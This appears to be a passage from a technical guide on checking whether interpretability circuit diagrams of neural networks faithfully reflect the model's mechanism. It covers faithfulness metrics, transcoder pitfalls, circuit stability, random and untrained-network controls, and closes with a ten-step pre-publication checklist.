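Using the graph to predict the whole pattern across layers is a much better test than looking only at the largest effect. The "Analytics" features affect "DAG" mainly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are in layer 13 and later. The effect of suppressing "Analytics" should therefore level off before layer 13, then shrink as the range of layers extends further, because the method blocks knock-on effects inside the range.

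### Wrong answers to 36 + 59

The addition diagram for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number suppressed the "6 + 9" features and the features for a sum ending in 5, but left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the numbers' approximate size had the opposite effect. These results support the arrows within each path and the absence of arrows between the paths.

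The model's wrong answers are harder to interpret. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "6" features, the model confidently answered 98. This looks as if it kept the 9 in the tens place and added the remaining last digit to itself, since 9 + 9 = 18. By the same logic, suppressing the "9" features should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91.

Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers, and a rough calculation supports their warning. If the tens digit stays at 9 and every last digit is equally likely, a guess has a 10% chance of being right. The chance that at least one of two guesses is right is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The diagram can keep its two kinds of path, but the caption should not claim that the model adds the remaining digit to itself. To test that idea, an author could write down the predicted wrong answers for 20 other additions before running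 them.

Two more interventions had less precise but more useful results. Suppressing the "6 + 9" features spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers. Suppressing the features for a sum ending in 95 spread them over a wider range, perhaps because the "near 92" features were still active. In both cases the model lost the exact answer but kept its approximate size, as we would expect if it computed the two along separate paths.

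### Three measures that are easy to confuse

**Output faithfulness** measures how much of the model's behaviour the parts in the diagram can produce alone. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* defines it as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is a score for the behaviour, C is the circuit, G is the full model and ∅ is the model with every candidate part switched off.

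**Completeness** applies the same formula to the model without the circuit:

f(G without C) = (m(G without C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

A low value is good here, because it means that little of the behaviour survives once the circuit is gone. (The completeness score of an attribution graph is a different quantity, for which high is good.)

Suppose the full model scores 10, the empty model 2, the circuit alone 8, and the model without the circuit 5. Output faithfulness is then 6/8, or 75%, and completeness is 3/8, or 37.5%. The circuit alone can produce most of the full model's improvement over the empty model, but the rest of the model can produce over a third of it without the circuit. The diagram may be right about the path it shows, but it leaves out a backup path.

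**Mechanistic faithfulness** measures whether the model uses the mechanism shown. High output faithfulness doesn't guarantee it, as Drori's circuits for choosing pronouns showed. One way to measure it is to make the same small change in the original and in the substitute that the diagram depicts, and then compare how the later activations respond. If Δ is the response in the original and Δ′ the response in the substitute, two common measures are

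cosine similarity = (Δ · Δ′) / (‖Δ‖ ‖Δ′‖)

normalised error = ‖Δ − Δ′‖² / ‖Δ‖²

The first compares only the direction of the two responses, while the second also depends on their size.

All three measures depend on how researchers switch parts off. They can set activations to zero, to their average, or to their values on a different input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that seemingly minor choices of this kind can change a circuit's score considerably. In the example above, suppose another method lowers the empty model's score from 2 to −10 but leaves the circuit's score at 8. Output faithfulness then rises from 75% to 90%. An author should report results from at least two methods, and treat a large gap between them as a finding about the circuit.

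### How well attribution graphs predict interventions

Case studies can't show how often an arrow is right, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader checks. In one, they switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the change in every later feature. The Spearman correlation between influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. They used a fixed range for this check, from the feature's own layer to two layers later, which avoids the bias from choosing the best range.

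A correlation of 0.72 means the graphs rank effects fairly well, not that 72% of the arrows are correct. Spearman correlation also ignores the size of the effects. The researchers took absolute values because influence has no sign, so an arrow drawn as excitatory that is really inhibitory would have scored just as well.

In a similar check on the output, a feature's influence along all paths predicted the effect of switching it off better than its direct arrow to the output did. Both were better predictors than the feature's activation. This supports ranking nodes by influence when pruning.

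The strictest check compared the original model with the local replacement model. One layer after a perturbation, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised error of about 0.4. For example, suppose the original's response is (10, 0) and the replacement's is (8, 6). Both vectors have length 10 but point about 37 degrees apart, which gives a cosine similarity of 80/100 = 0.8 and a normalised error of (2² + 6²)/100 = 0.4.

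The errors compounded over later layers, and the size of the response became inaccurate much faster than its direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation denominators caused this, because in the original model a growing denominator would limit the growth of a perturbation.

Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size, even though they leave less of the computation to error nodes. An author therefore can't assume that a graph that leaves less to error nodes is closer to the model's mechanism. The results also suggest that an arrow between neighbouring layers needs only modest evidence, while a path through ten layers needs an intervention at its start and measurements at each box along the way.

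### An accurate substitute with the wrong mechanism

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output almost perfectly and still compute it differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small example in which the right mechanism is known. A one-layer network outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each output depends on one input and no others. When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it learned almost exactly these features. He then made one input appear repeatedly in the training data. This input, p, has a 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. With p making up only 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that detects p as a whole and writes all three outputs at once:

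y = p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

Olah calls a feature dedicated to a single input, p, a datapoint feature. The sparsity penalty favors it because the penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. But the original network has no such feature and treats p like any other input.

With λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature's activation on p is 3 − 2 = 1, which gives the right output. The next table compares the two mechanisms on the first three positions, assuming the transcoder's other features are inactive.

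| Input | Original network | Datapoint feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 0.5, 1) | (1, 0.5, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

A diagram for p would have one box with three outgoing arrows instead of three separate boxes. It would have no error node, since the output is exactly right. Only the change to the second input reveals the mistake, because it should affect one output but affects all three.

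A transcoder could memorise text that is common in its training data, such as a software licence, and represent the whole licence with one feature. That feature would be correct if the language model had also memorised the licence, so its existence alone doesn't show whether the diagram is faithful. An author could change one word of the licence and check whether the original model's later activations respond as the diagram predicts.

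Olah also tried a remedy based on the Jacobian, the table of how fast each of a layer's outputs changes with each input. In the first three rows and columns, the original network's table at p has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the datapoint feature's table has a 1 in all nine places. Penalising the difference between the tables during training removed the datapoint feature, although some other features remained slightly distorted.

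It is unclear how well this would work in a real model. Superposition blurs the original's Jacobian, so Olah doesn't think a transcoder should match it perfectly. A transcoder could also avoid the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active. He describes the study as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims.

Cross-layer transcoders can also go wrong by replacing a chain of steps with a sum of one-step connections that gives the same answers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model that computes logical functions in several steps, so the correct circuit is known. This makes it more plausible that the short Copenhagen graph hides steps that exist in the original model, and gives another reason to run the test on the Denmark features suggested earlier.

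### Whether another diagram fits equally well

Even a diagram that passes its tests may not be the only one that would. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They scored a circuit by the share of inputs on which it disagreed with the full network:

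circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which they agree / all inputs)

Many different circuits had an error of zero. A single circuit could also have several valid interpretations, as a simplified example with two neurons shows:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)
h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)
output = h₁ − 2h₂

| Inputs a and b | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

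Two different sets of labels fit every row. One author might label h₁ "at least one input is on" and h₂ "both are on", so that the output means "at least one but not both". Another might label h₁ "exactly one is on", because it equals 1 only in that case, and leave out h₂ as irrelevant.

Intervening on h₂ distinguishes the diagrams. If both inputs are 1 and a researcher sets h₂ to 0, the output changes from 0 to 2. The second diagram has no h₂, so it wrongly predicts no change.

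Interventions can't always show which diagram is right. Méloux and colleagues started from candidate algorithms and looked for parts of tiny networks that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. More than one algorithm passed perfectly, and a single algorithm could match several parts of the same network. Larger networks may allow fewer or more alternatives, but passing such a test doesn't prove that a diagram is right.

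The purpose of a figure determines how much it matters that other diagrams also fit the model. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic standard, under which an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or help people control it, and two different diagrams can both meet that standard. But if the caption reads "how the model computes XOR", the author has to rule out the alternatives or show them.

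### Stability across examples

An easy way to find alternative circuits is to repeat the search with different examples of the same behaviour. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) did this for image classes in two vision transformers. They found 20 circuits per class, each from a different sample of 128 photographs. Their diagrams connect attention heads and MLPs.

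Circuits for the same class had an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8, using the measure CircuitKIT applies to nodes. At 0.6, two circuits of 100 arrows each share 75 arrows. About a third of the arrows (34.5%) appeared in at least 90% of the runs. Arrows from attention heads were the least stable, and overlap rose steadily as the sample size grew from 8 to 128 photographs.

Żukowska and colleagues interpret the variation as real redundancy, with several overlapping circuits that can each perform the task. They also note that small differences early in the search can grow into large ones later. These two explanations need different captions, and more photographs help to distinguish them. If the differences fade with larger samples, they were probably noise.

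A figure based on 20 runs, unlike one based on a single run, can show how often each arrow appears. The author could use black for arrows that appear in at least 18 runs and grey for the rest, and print the count beside the arrows that matter to the argument.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this idea into a guarantee. Their method deletes random examples from the dataset, searches for a circuit, and repeats this many times. A part counts as certified "in" if the share of runs that include it is above a threshold τ, and as certified "out" if the share that exclude it is above τ. Otherwise, the method abstains. With high statistical confidence, certified decisions stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

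r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(probability of deleting each example), rounded down

At a threshold of 0.95, r is 5 when the chance of deletion is 90% and 0 when it is 50%. A useful guarantee therefore requires finding nearly the same circuit from a small fraction of the data.

The certified circuits were smaller and often more accurate, by up to 56% on unusual images. In a circuit for African crocodiles, the method kept neurons for teeth and abstained on one for birds. But a stable circuit can still be wrong. If every crocodile photograph contained muddy water, a neuron for muddy water could be certified too. The guarantee also covers only changes to the examples, not a change of search method or dictionary.

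### Random circuits and untrained networks

A high score means little without a comparison. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, removing the best feature circuits destroyed more than 99% of the class score, averaged over circuits of different sizes, but removing random features still destroyed 78% to 90%. Output faithfulness distinguished the two much better, with random circuits scoring 27% to 30% and the best ones scoring 82% to 94%.

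The same paper also tested the connections by switching off a circuit's nodes in one layer and measuring how much its later nodes weakened. The average drop was 54% to 55%, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. The connections are better than chance, but about a third of the activation would have disappeared with a random circuit too.

Żukowska and colleagues ran a similar control on a model that matches pictures with captions. Adding words for weapons to the captions fooled the model in 11.7% of cases. Suppressing activity along the arrows of a weapon circuit lowered this to about 5%, and suppressing it along as many random arrows lowered it to about 9%. Roughly 40% of the improvement therefore didn't depend on choosing the right arrows.

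An untrained network is a control for the search method. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* cites earlier work in which similar methods searched networks with random weights and found circuits that performed well on vision tasks. Such a network has learned nothing, so the search must have created the ability. If a search finds an equally small and accurate circuit in an untrained copy of the model, the accuracy of the circuit found in the trained model is not evidence of a learned mechanism.

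### A checklist before publication

The tests below are ordered so that those that take less work come first. Before testing, the author should write down every claim in the diagram and the strength, layers and predicted result of each intervention. Labels need separate tests on new inputs, such as the human forced-choice tests described earlier.

| Test | What failure looks like | What to do |
|---|---|---|
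| 1. Suppress each main box | The output barely changes, even at a higher strength | **Correct:** remove the box, unless suppressing it together with a suspected backup changes the output. In that case, draw both |
| 2. Suppress an unrelated set of features of the same size and at the same strength | The output changes just as much | **Withdraw** the claim that the chosen box has a special role |
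| 3. Measure the boxes two or more steps further on | The next box weakens, but later boxes and the output don't | **Correct:** redraw the path. **Withdraw** the figure if this was its main path |
| 4. Check the sign of each main arrow | Suppressing an "excitatory" box raises its target | **Correct** the arrow and look for a missing route |
| 5. Check the important gaps | A box affects another with no path between them | **Correct:** add an arrow, or a note if the effect appears only when attention can change |
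| 6. Vary the layer range and the way of switching parts off | The effect appears in only one range or with only one method | **Qualify:** print all the results. **Withdraw** the claim if the graph predicted a different pattern |
| 7. Change one word or one detail of the input | The model's response doesn't match the diagram's prediction | **Qualify** if only the size is wrong. **Withdraw** the mechanism if the wrong parts respond |
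| 8. Repeat the search with new examples and another dictionary | Minor boxes come and go, or the main path changes | **Qualify** in the first case by marking unstable parts. In the second, **withdraw** the claim that this is the model's mechanism |
| 9. Run the search on an untrained network | It finds a circuit that is just as small and accurate | **Withdraw** accuracy as evidence, and keep the figure only if the interventions support it |
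| 10. Draw the most plausible rival diagram and find an intervention on which the two disagree | The rival predicts the result better, or no available test separates them | **Correct:** replace the diagram if the rival wins. **Qualify** by printing both if neither does |
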